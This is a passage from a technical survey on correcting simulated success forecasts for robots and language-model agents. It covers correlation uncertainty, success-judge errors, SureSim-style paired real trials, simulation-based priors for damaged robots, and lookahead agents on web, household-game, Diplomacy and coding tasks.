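The mean gaps aren't directly comparable. Davies and colleagues averaged over eight rates from 300 attempts each. Li and colleagues averaged over 24 rates from only ten attempts each, so one wrong verdict can change a rate by 10 points.

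The highest correlations come from tests against another simulator. PrimeSim's 2.8-point difference, for example, is between PrimeSim and the simulator LIBERO. If LIBERO overestimated a real robot's success rate by 15 points, a world model that copied LIBERO perfectly would too. These tests are useful because a researcher can run thousands of attempts from identical starting positions, but they don't measure the whole sim-to-real gap.

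### What a correlation over a few policies can show

A high correlation can be quite uncertain with so few policies. The table gives approximate 95% intervals from the standard method, Fisher's transformation, which treats the policies as a random sample from a larger group.

| Number of policies | Observed correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
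| 20 | 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.90 over five policies is therefore compatible with almost no relationship in the larger group those policies came from. PrimeSim's 0.99 over eight is much stronger evidence. The chance of guessing the right order is 1 in 40,320 for eight policies, compared with 1 in 120 for five and 1 in 6 for three. The difference between PersistWorld's 0.82 and Ctrl-World's 0.80 means very little. If the 0.82 comes from nine pairs of task and policy, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.96.

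These intervals are probably too optimistic, because the policies are rarely a random sample. Many are checkpoints from one training run, and later checkpoints tend to be better in several ways at once. They might move more smoothly, for example, and a world model that gave higher scores to smooth movement would rank them correctly without predicting grasps at all. The same model could overestimate the success of a policy of a different design that moves smoothly but misses the object.

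The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ in ability. Davies and colleagues deliberately chose policies that differed clearly, and it is much easier to tell a success rate of 29% from 85% than 82% from 85%. Wan2.2's correlation was 0.91 over all eight policies but about −0.1 over the best three. Three points are far too few to establish a correlation, and with 300 attempts each, even the simulator's order for those three is uncertain. But a developer near the end of a project is usually comparing policies this close, and the 0.91 is little help in choosing between them.

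The comparison is also noisier when there are few real trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator would then often seem to disagree with the real robot, so a modest correlation may be partly due to noise in the real trials.

A correlation should therefore be reported with the number of policies, their range of success rates and an uncertainty interval, though the evidence above doesn't show that the simulators are bad at ranking. The gap between simulated and real rates needs a separate estimate, which Badithela and colleagues' SureSim method obtains from paired trials.

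### Errors of the success judge

People judging the videos don't always agree. Li and colleagues had three people check 960 generated videos for defects without knowing which model had made them. Any two annotators agreed 87% of the time on average about whether an interaction looked physically plausible. Majority voting reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it doesn't help if all three miss the same defect, for example because the camera can't see a gap between the gripper and an object.

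Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. If a video ends just as a bowl touches the plate, for instance, nobody can tell whether the bowl would have stayed there. A judge who has to choose between success and failure must then guess, and a habit of guessing "success" makes the forecasts too high. In a separate check of grasps, Liu and colleagues let annotators answer "unknown".

Automatic judges are cheaper, but their rules can bias the results. In the PrimeSim test, an attempt counted as a success if a classifier accepted any one of its generated images. If such a classifier wrongly accepted one image in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would pass 18% of failed attempts that were 200 images long. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring images look alike, but longer videos would still create more chances for a false success. Liu and colleagues instead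 averaged the highest-scoring parts of each video and compared the result with a fixed threshold, so a single odd image has less effect.

A judge can also do well on ordinary videos but worse on generated ones, where objects blur, change shape or disappear. To check this, Liu and colleagues replayed in LIBERO the actions that policies had chosen inside the world models, then compared the results with the judge's verdicts on the generated videos. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives successes and failures equal weight. Late in training, the score was 86% for GroundedDream and 80% for the original model, with the same judge. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge and some from the videos, and this test can't separate the two.

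Plain accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. The network that Li and colleagues trained to find defects was 97% accurate at spotting a deformed or missing robot arm, but its macro-F1 was only 69%. Most videos had no such defect, so a network that labeled every video "no defect" would also have been highly accurate. Likewise, when nearly every attempt fails, a success judge that labeled every attempt a failure would be highly accurate.

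If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Let s be the share of successful videos that the judge passes and f the share of failed videos that it passes. If the true success rate among the videos is p, the judge will on average report:

q = f + (s − f)p

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and it passes 74% of the delivery robot's simulated runs. The corrected success rate is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 80%. The correction also magnifies random errors, here by a factor of 1.25, and it becomes useless as the judge's pass rates for successes and failures approach each other, because its verdicts are then close to random.

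To use the formula, someone has to label a sample of generated videos from similar policies and tasks, because s and f may differ for others. The formula gives a better estimate of how often the robot succeeds in the videos, but it doesn't correct the world model's errors. If a video shows a perfect lift where the real robot would miss the grasp, the judge correctly passes it and the false success stays in the forecast.

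## Correcting a simulated forecast with a few real trials

If a simulator overestimates the delivery robot's success rate by 15 percentage points, a few real deliveries can reveal the error, and the robot can subtract it from its forecast. Badithela and colleagues' SureSim method does this for robot arms by comparing real and simulated attempts in the same settings. Most robotics studies run only 20 to 40 real trials, so each one needs to be as informative as possible.

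### How SureSim works

1. The evaluator draws settings at random from the range in which the robot will work. For the delivery robot, a setting might be an address, a time of day and the weather.
2. The evaluator builds a simulated twin of each setting.
3. The policy runs in every twin, and a success judge scores each run.
4. The evaluator picks a few of the settings at random and runs the real robot there.
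5. For each of these, the evaluator subtracts the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction, which the evaluator adds to the simulated average.

As a formula, the estimate is:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here n is the number of settings with both a real and a simulated run, and N is the number with only a simulated run. Yᵢ is the real score in setting i, and fᵢ is the simulated score in the same setting. The first sum covers the N simulated-only settings, and the second covers the n settings with both runs.

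Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 paired trials and succeeds in 55% of them in reality and 70% in simulation. In another 500 simulated runs, it succeeds 72% of the time. The corrected estimate is 0.72 + (0.55 − 0.70), or 57%. This is 2 points above the 55% measured in the real trials because the 20 paired settings were slightly harder than usual in simulation. SureSim's main version also includes the paired runs in the simulated average, which gives 56.9%.

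The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the simulator is. If the simulator overrates the robot by 15 points, the first term is 15 points too high on average and the second is 15 points too low, so the two errors cancel. This holds whether the error comes from the map, the simulated policy or the judge of the simulated runs. But a judge that misreads the real trials would still bias the result.

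*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for combining a small set of measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. In one application, people classify a few galaxies by shape and a computer classifies the rest. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

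### Why the average bias doesn't affect the interval

The correction removes the average bias, but the paired differences also vary from setting to setting. The more they vary, the less certain the correction is. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

More simulated runs shrink only the second term. The table shows two simulators in which the delivery robot succeeds in 14 of the 20 paired settings, while the real robot succeeds in 11. The intervals are approximate because they assume normally distributed errors.

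| Outcome in the 20 paired settings | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 11 | 8 |
| Success only in simulation | 3 | 6 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 3 |
| Failure in both | 6 | 3 |
| Corrected estimate | 57% | 57% |
| 95% interval | ±16 points | ±29 points |

Both simulators are 15 points too optimistic, but the first is wrong about only 3 settings and the second about 9. The 20 real trials alone would give an estimate of 55%, plus or minus 22 points. The first simulator therefore improves the estimate and the second makes it worse. Even with the first, the interval runs from 41% to 73%, so an operator who requires a 50% chance of success still can't be sure the robot meets that requirement.

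*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this relationship to plan how many measurements a study needs. The variance of the differences is:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f)

The covariance, Cov(Y, f), is large when real and simulated scores rise and fall together. With plenty of simulated runs, an interval of ±10 points would take about 49 paired trials with the first simulator and 164 with the second. Without a simulator, it would take 95 real trials.

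A simulator can have the right average and still not help. Suppose every delivery has a 55% chance of success, whatever the street or the weather. A perfect simulator also succeeds 55% of the time, but its successes are uncorrelated with the real ones, because chance alone decides each outcome. The differences between paired real and simulated outcomes then vary more than the real outcomes do.

The correlation here is across individual trials of one policy. A correlation across the average success rates of several policies, the kind reported for most video world models, doesn't show whether the correction will work well.

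### Tests on a real robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed the model in a physics simulator. For the extra simulated runs, they used up to 2,100 objects from an existing collection.

The first policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random movements and refines them in steps. It had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato. The second was π₀, which the researchers had trained further on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task, with partial credit in between, so the averages below are not success rates.

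| Test | Real average | Simulated average | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 24.6% | 18.8% | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 82.5% | 82.0% | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 98.3% | 93.2% | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

To measure how many real trials the method saved, the researchers computed an interval from 60 paired trials, then counted how many real trials alone would give an equally narrow interval. For the diffusion policy, each trial was one object's average score over five real attempts, so 60 trials meant 300 attempts.

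The simulator underrated the robot by 5 to 6 points in both the first and last tests, but of those two, it saved trials only in the first. Its average was nearly perfect in the second test, yet it saved slightly less there than in the first. The last test left out the hardest starting position, and π₀ did so well that there was little variation left to predict, so the simulator's errors added more noise than its predictions removed.

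In the second test, the interval barely narrowed after 500 simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. To make the pairs agree better, the researchers had already used the same random seed in both worlds and averaged 20 simulated runs from positions close to each real position.

For the diffusion policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which suggests a saving of nearly half the trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals have a stricter guarantee. They are valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits, whereas intervals from the usual approximation can be too narrow when there are few trials.

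The guarantee requires the paired and extra settings to come from the same distribution, which was only roughly true here. In the second test, π₀ averaged 82.0% in simulation with the paired objects but 77.2% with the extra ones. The corrected estimate would be about 78%, but the real average was 82.5%. If the extra objects were harder, the correction moved the estimate away from the correct success rate for the objects used in the real trials.

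### Giving a weak simulator less weight

One way to avoid harm from a poor simulator is to multiply its scores by a weight, λ:

μ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the average real score, f̄_N is the simulated average in the extra settings, and f̄_n is the simulated average in the paired ones. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the best weight, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the variance is:

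(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With unlimited simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. For the second simulator in the delivery example, the best weight is about 0.07. The estimate becomes 55.1%, almost the same as from the real trials alone.

Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator that rebuilt recorded scenes. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 extra simulated scenes, 138 real ones gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes would have given alone. For a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding simulated trials reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3%. They then trained a small network to predict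 the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training the network used some of the real trials, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

The best weight also has to be estimated from the real trials, which is hard when there are few of them. Mani and colleagues show that errors in the weight can make the estimate worse than using no simulator. With normally distributed scores and unlimited simulated runs, the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real trials. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 real trials and 0.13 with 60. Using the same trials to choose the weight and compute the estimate also tends to make the interval too narrow. In tests with artificial data, Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals from *Sim2Val* could miss the true average more often than they should,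 especially with many simulated runs.

### Real trials without simulated twins

Building a twin of every real setting is sometimes impractical. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the twins with a network that predicts the real outcome from whatever is easy to observe. In one test, a robot arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. They trained the network on 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy and then on 100 real attempts. It learned to predict success from the first camera image, which shows, for example, whether the cubes lie far apart and so are hard to stack.

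The researchers also photographed 200 arrangements of the real cubes without running the robot. They replaced the simulated average with the average prediction for these photographs, then corrected it with the real attempts, using a network that had not trained on each attempt to predict it. This consistently gave a less variable estimate than the 100 real attempts alone. The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from a driving test in which a detailed simulator stood in for the real world.

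An evaluator can also choose the real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests methods for choosing, within a budget of 100 real trials, which combinations of camera angle, table height and object position to try. But if an evaluator deliberately chooses difficult settings, the plain average of the differences is no longer the right correction, because it gives those settings too much weight.

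### What the corrected number applies to

The 57% applies only to the policy that made the 20 real deliveries. If the developers retrain it, the simulated forecast for the new version may be too high by 5 points or by 30, and they need new pairs to find out. If they compare ten policies and choose the one with the highest corrected estimate, selection bias returns, because the corrections also contain random errors.

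The estimate also applies only to the kinds of settings the evaluator sampled. Twenty deliveries in dry weather can't correct a forecast for snow, and the interval won't widen when the weather changes. A robot needs a separate check to detect such a change, such as the surprise index that triggers a new forecast in FaMSeC.

The 57% is also an average over settings. If half the routes are cobbled, the robot might succeed on 90% of paved routes and 24% of cobbled ones. Subtracting 15 points from each route's forecast would not recover those two rates. The evaluator could estimate each rate separately, but would have fewer pairs for each. Adjusting forecasts for individual attempts requires fitting a rule to many forecasts and their outcomes, as researchers do when they rescale the confidence that language models state.

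### Simulated performance as a prior belief

An older method gives each option its own correction. Cully, Clune and colleagues developed it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) for a six-legged robot that has to find a new way to walk after damage. The robot starts with simulated results as its prior belief (what it expects before it has real evidence) and revises that belief after each real trial.

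Before the robot is deployed, an algorithm tries 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged copy, which takes about two weeks on one computer. It groups the gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest in each group, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

If the robot suddenly slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map for a few seconds and measures its speed. It then revises its prediction for every gait x:

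μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(Pₜ − P(χₜ))

P(x) is the gait's simulated speed. Pₜ lists the real speeds of the t gaits tried, and P(χₜ) lists their simulated speeds, so the bracket contains the paired differences, as in SureSim. The vector k measures how similar gait x is to each gait tried. The matrix K contains the similarities among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Using its inverse keeps near-identical trials from counting twice. The model is a Gaussian process, so it also gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

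Suppose gait A walks at 0.30 metres per second in simulation but only 0.10 on the damaged robot. Gait B has a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.5 to A, so it receives half of A's correction of −0.20 and its predicted speed falls to 0.18. Gait C uses the legs quite differently, so its similarity to A is close to zero and its predicted speed stays at 0.25. The robot adds a small bonus for uncertainty to each predicted speed and picks the gait with the highest total, so it tries C next.

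The robot stops when the best real speed so far is at least 90% of the highest prediction for any gait:

max(Pₜ) ≥ 0.9 × max μₜ(x)

If C reaches 0.24 and no gait has a prediction above 0.26, the search ends. Stopping shows only that the robot's map predicts little improvement. If the damage has made every gait slow, the search can end with a slow one.

Cully and colleagues ran the procedure 240 times on the physical robot, in six conditions that included missing and unpowered legs. In the four damage conditions, the standard gait slowed to about 0.04 metres per second. The robot found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, after a median of eight trials and about a minute. It reached the limit of 20 trials in only two runs. This is strong evidence that a wrong simulation can still guide a search, but the study didn't measure how accurate the robot's revised predictions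 were for gaits it hadn't tried.

### Later versions

A gait that does well for a few seconds may not keep working. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) therefore has a simulated robot run each gait repeatedly in advance and learn how its performance changes. After damage, the robot makes up to ten short trials, each starting from wherever the last one left it. It ranks gaits by their predicted performance minus part of the uncertainty. Over 108 tasks, the final gait scored 0.106 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than with a method modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, and very poor results were 27.8 percentage points less common. All the tests were in simulation, and scores remained low after a leg was lost or broken.

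Other researchers don't use the simulated map. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a real robot learns its own collection of skills and searches them by the older method after damage. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) compares search methods on equal terms by giving soft robots of different shapes one standard gait and nine real-style trials, with no collection of alternatives.

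Real trials can also be used to change the simulator itself. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) train a policy in randomised simulators, test it on the real robot, and use the result to choose a new range of masses, lengths or friction values. They repeat this until the real reward passes a set threshold. The method selects simulators that produce good policies, even if they predict the real reward poorly, so a success forecast from the final simulator would still need correcting.

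## Language-model agents that imagine the results of their actions

Some language-model agents write down what they expect each action to do before they choose one, because they can't always try the actions first. A delivery robot can check its forecast by making twenty real trips, but an agent that shops online can't click "Place order" just to see what happens, since the click may spend the user's money.

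### How WebDreamer looks ahead

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced a web agent called WebDreamer. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model looks at the current page and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. It then drops any that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
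3. It rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages the ratings over several simulations of the same action.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and looks at the real page that results.

In one example, the agent chooses between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box. It chooses "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. This score doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, because an action that looks on track in every simulation scores 0.5 regardless of how often such tasks succeed.

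The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o in every role.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | WebDreamer | Search on the real site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

The last column is for an agent that tries actions for real and goes back when they don't work. It did slightly better than WebDreamer but took more than four times as long. It also needs a site that researchers can reset, which rules out the live websites in the other two benchmarks.

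These results come from looking one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead helped less, though it beat no lookahead. From the second step on, the agent has to imagine its own next action as well as the page. It tended to imagine useful actions even when the predicted page offered no way to take them, so most paths seemed to lead towards success and were hard to tell apart. This error matters more for a success forecast, which has to follow the task to its end.

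### One model in three roles

In this version of WebDreamer, GPT-4o is the policy, the world model and the success judge. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly predicts that a "Continue" button will open a review page, when the button places the order. The policy proposes clicking the button, the world model describes a review page, and the judge rates that result as on track. Running more simulations repeats the mistake. The judge's instructions include a warning that the imagined changes may be wrong, but the judge has no better information about the button.

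Gu and colleagues also trained a small, separate world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. It came within 2 percentage points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. Before this training, looking ahead with the same model worked no better than not looking ahead on two of them.

To check whether the simulation caused the gains, Gu and colleagues removed it and had the judge rate the actions alone. Most of the improvement disappeared. But removing the simulation also removes a passage of text about each action, so this test can't show whether the gains came from the prediction or just from the extra description.

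### The household experiment

Chen and Chen designed an experiment to separate the two. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects and puts them somewhere, sometimes after cleaning, heating or cooling them. They collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision had four possible actions, including one that the game would not allow, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had already left. A planning program with access to the location of every object identified the action that led to the shortest solution. A random choice would be right about 26% of the time.

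A language model scored each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The researchers changed only the note that came with each action. The first row of the table gives the accuracy without notes, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
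| Purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Simulations shuffled between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True results, success and failure flipped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True results shuffled between actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True results, contents hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True results | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

False notes lowered accuracy and true ones raised it, but the models' own simulations made almost no difference. According to Chen and Chen, the earlier study *Web Agents with World Models* found something similar on websites. Using an untrained language model as a world model could be worse than not simulating at all, even though the same agent chose much better when it saw the true results.

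Some of the advantage of true results comes from facts that no model could predict, such as what is inside a closed drawer. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new. True results raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1. When the contents were hidden, true results still showed whether the action worked, which raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Llama-8B but only about 2.5 for the larger models.

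### Describing the intended result

In one decision, the agent was at a garbage can that contained a CD it needed. Without notes, Llama-8B correctly gave its highest score to taking the CD. Another option was to go to the garbage can, which would have done nothing in the real game because the agent was already there. But Llama-8B's simulation described arriving there and finding the CD, which raised that option's score from 6.82 to 7.47, the highest of any option.

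Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked, including every attempt to go somewhere the agent already was. It mostly described the intended result of an action. If it made the same kind of error while simulating a plan with one impossible step, the resulting forecast would usually be that the plan succeeds.

Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B made this mistake for only 25% and 27% of the impossible actions, but their simulations didn't help either. The simulations caught failures most often when the scorer had already ranked the impossible action last without any note. They flagged the failure in 84% and 80% of those cases, but in only 62% of the remaining decisions.

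Simulations did help when they came from a more capable model. Qwen-27B's simulations raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama-8B's simulations lowered the accuracy of the larger models by 2.5 and 3.3 points. This is a good reason to use a separate world model, provided it predicts the environment better than the agent does.

Chen and Chen also told the models to check whether an action was possible before simulating it. The share of impossible actions described as successful fell to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B. Accuracy barely changed, and Llama-8B wrongly reported about a quarter of the possible actions as failures. The check could still improve success forecasts by the two larger models, because a forecast needs more than the right order of actions.

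### Why whole games still improved

The researchers then had Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps, proposing their own actions.

| How the agent chose | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, no scoring | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Scores without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Scores with shuffled simulations | 76.1% | – |
| Scores with the purpose of each action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
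| Scores with recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Scores with the model's own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Scores with true results | 88.8% | 77.6% |

With simulation, Qwen-27B now won 12 more games than with scoring without notes, about the same gain as with true results. But most of what it imagined was still wrong. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the object it needed somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. That is about twice the 16% for first visits without lookahead, so the guesses did reflect where household objects tend to be, but they would have been far too confident as forecasts.

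The recalled observations account for 8 of the 12 extra games the agent won. These notes contain no predictions, only what the agent last saw at a place or a statement that it hasn't been there. The history gets longer as a game goes on, and an action such as "go to shelf 4" doesn't show that shelf 4 was empty ten steps earlier. A simulation of going back there usually repeats that fact next to the action.

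In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, and then searched the same twelve shelves again. With simulations, it imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser, searched several new places, found a watch in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps. Across all its games, simulation cut the average length from 17.3 steps to 13.7, and the share of moves that returned to a place already visited from 39% to 32%.

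This may also be why simulation did not improve the single decisions. Half of them came within the first three steps of a game, when the agent had little to recall.

Chen and Chen conclude that simulation mainly restates what the agent already knows. The evidence is fairly strong for Qwen-27B but weaker for Gemma-31B, whose 1.5-point gain from recalled observations could be due to chance. Gemma-31B succeeded slightly less often with simulation than without any scoring. For Qwen-27B, recall and simulation differed by only four games, too few to show that imagining new results added anything.

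The study covers one-step lookahead in a single text game with fixed rules, and each version of the agent played with only one random seed. Larger models may also have learned more about websites than these models had learned about the game. So the results show only that WebDreamer's test without simulation couldn't rule out restating known facts as the source of its gains, not that this was the source.

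### Looking up real results

If much of the benefit comes from recalling facts, an agent could store them and look them up. In *WebATLAS*, Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sent exploring agents through websites in advance and recorded what each action led to. When the main agent later considers an action, it retrieves the recorded result instead of imagining one. The system succeeded on 63% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 53.9% for the best earlier system. It also had a planner and a memory for each site's rules, so the stored results account for only part of the improvement.

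When nobody has tried an action, the method can't predict its result, and the lookup returns a generic placeholder. Exploring is also risky on a live shop, because an exploring agent might place the order that the main agent is supposed to avoid.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines when agents call a simulator and how they interpret its output. According to Chen and Chen's summary, it found that agents rarely use even an accurate simulator well.

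### When other players' moves are unknown

In the household game, nothing changes until the agent acts, but in many other settings people make their own decisions at the same time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as world models for two such settings, Diplomacy and Polymarket, in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them all out at once. On Polymarket, people bet on future events.

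The researchers gave each world model either everyone's actions or only the agent's. A version of Qwen3-8B they trained on Diplomacy records predicted the next board perfectly 65.1% of the time with everyone's orders, but only 20.8% with one player's. On Polymarket, another version predicted whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise with 65.5% accuracy given everyone's trades and 60.2% given only the agent's. The drop is smaller on Polymarket because most of the tests involved a large trade by the agent, which often moves the price by itself.

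Diplomacy has a rules engine that can work out the result of any set of orders, so the researchers could test whole plans in the game. They used DipNet, an existing program that imitates human players, to play both the agent and its opponents from 500 starting boards. The language model served only as the world model. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) after ten phases as it had at the start.

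DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the engine. It then played inside each world model, and the researchers replayed its orders in the engine, where the opponents reacted to the real board.

| World model | Own orders only: in the model | Own orders only: replayed | All orders: in the model | All orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
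| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When given only the agent's orders, the trained models predicted success about twice as often as it occurred when the researchers replayed the plans. Part of this difference arises because a replayed plan is a fixed list of orders. It can't be adjusted to the real board, as DipNet's play normally is, and some of its orders may no longer be legal.

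The right comparison for the forecast of DipNet as a policy is the 65.0% it achieved directly. By that measure, the trained models' forecasts were about 18 points too high, but with everyone's orders they were about 9 points too low.

GPT-6-Luna's 61.0% is close to the real rate, but probably by luck, because it predicted the next board perfectly only 6.7% of the time. An impossible or unreadable board also ended the simulated game as a failure, which may have hidden some of the model's overestimation of its success.

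The other forecasts may have been too high because the models always wrote the most likely next piece of text, so each simulation contained only one version of what the opponents might do. Suppose a neighbour has a 30% chance of attacking in each of five rounds. No attack is the most likely outcome in every round, so a simulation that always picks the most likely outcome will never include an attack, even though the chance of at least one is 83%. The simulated monsters in the Doom experiment stopped firing at low temperature for much the same reason.

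Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of possible moves by other players, but they didn't test whether this would correct the forecasts. Developers who test agents against simulated users also need those users to behave in a range of ways.

More training data helped far less when the model wasn't given the opponents' orders. Trained on 320,000 examples instead of 20,000, Qwen3-8B predicted 93.8% of boards perfectly from everyone's orders, but only 24.4% from the agent's alone. The forecasts may have become somewhat less optimistic with more data. In a separate test, the success rate was 72.5% in games simulated by Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 320,000 examples, compared with 62.9% in the engine. That test used different starting boards and a slightly more random player, so its 10-point error isn't directly comparable with the earlier 18-point error.

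The same world model also showed selection bias. When it chose from a longer list of possible orders, the predicted gain in supply centres grew but the real gain didn't. When it had the other players' orders, which a real player doesn't have, choosing from ten options worked almost as well as using the rules engine.

### Predicting what a program will do

Language models have done better at simulating code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of programs, including ones the models had written themselves. The researchers first ran millions of Python functions and recorded how the variables changed line by line. Another language model turned these records into about 80 million plain-language explanations. The researchers trained their models on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to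 reward each correct prediction.

One of the models was CWM, an openly available model for programming. After training, it correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on CodeContests problems and 86.5% of the time on LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the original release.

The trained model could use these predictions to correct its code. Competition problems usually come with one to four public tests, each with an input and the expected output. The model wrote a program, predicted its output on each test, and compared this with the expected output. It then submitted the program or wrote a new version, up to a limit of ten. Whether the submitted program counted as correct depended partly on private tests, which the model never saw.

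| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve problems, no feedback | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Feedback from predicted output | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Feedback from real output | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted output came within about 2 points of real output, although it provided only about half of the improvement over no feedback.

In one problem, the task was to decide whether a person could produce a certain word by pressing Backspace instead of some of the letters. The model's first program didn't allow for pressing Backspace when nothing had been typed. The model simulated the program and correctly predicted that it would output "NO" in all four cases, although two of the answers should have been "YES". It then found and fixed the mistake. This simulation followed what the code did, whereas Llama-8B had usually described what an action was supposed to do.

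This ability depended on the training. When the researchers applied the same procedure to Qwen3-32B without that training, the success rate fell by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench. The model often predicted the wrong output and also ignored the feedback.

An agent that counted passing the public tests as success would overestimate its success rate even if it simulated those tests perfectly. With feedback from real output, 86.1% of the submitted CodeContests programs passed the public tests, but only 65.3% were correct. The agent's forecast would be about 21 points too high, because the public tests are a few simple examples that incorrect programs can also pass.

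### Why code is easier to simulate

Training explains part of the difference between code and the household game ALFWorld. Chen and Chen didn't train their models to simulate the game, whereas Maimon and colleagues could create millions of training examples by running programs and recording the correct answers. Training can also help with other text environments. *From Word to World* (2025) found that trained models could keep a consistent account of a situation over many steps, but this depended on the environment's complexity and how well the training data covered the agent's behaviour.

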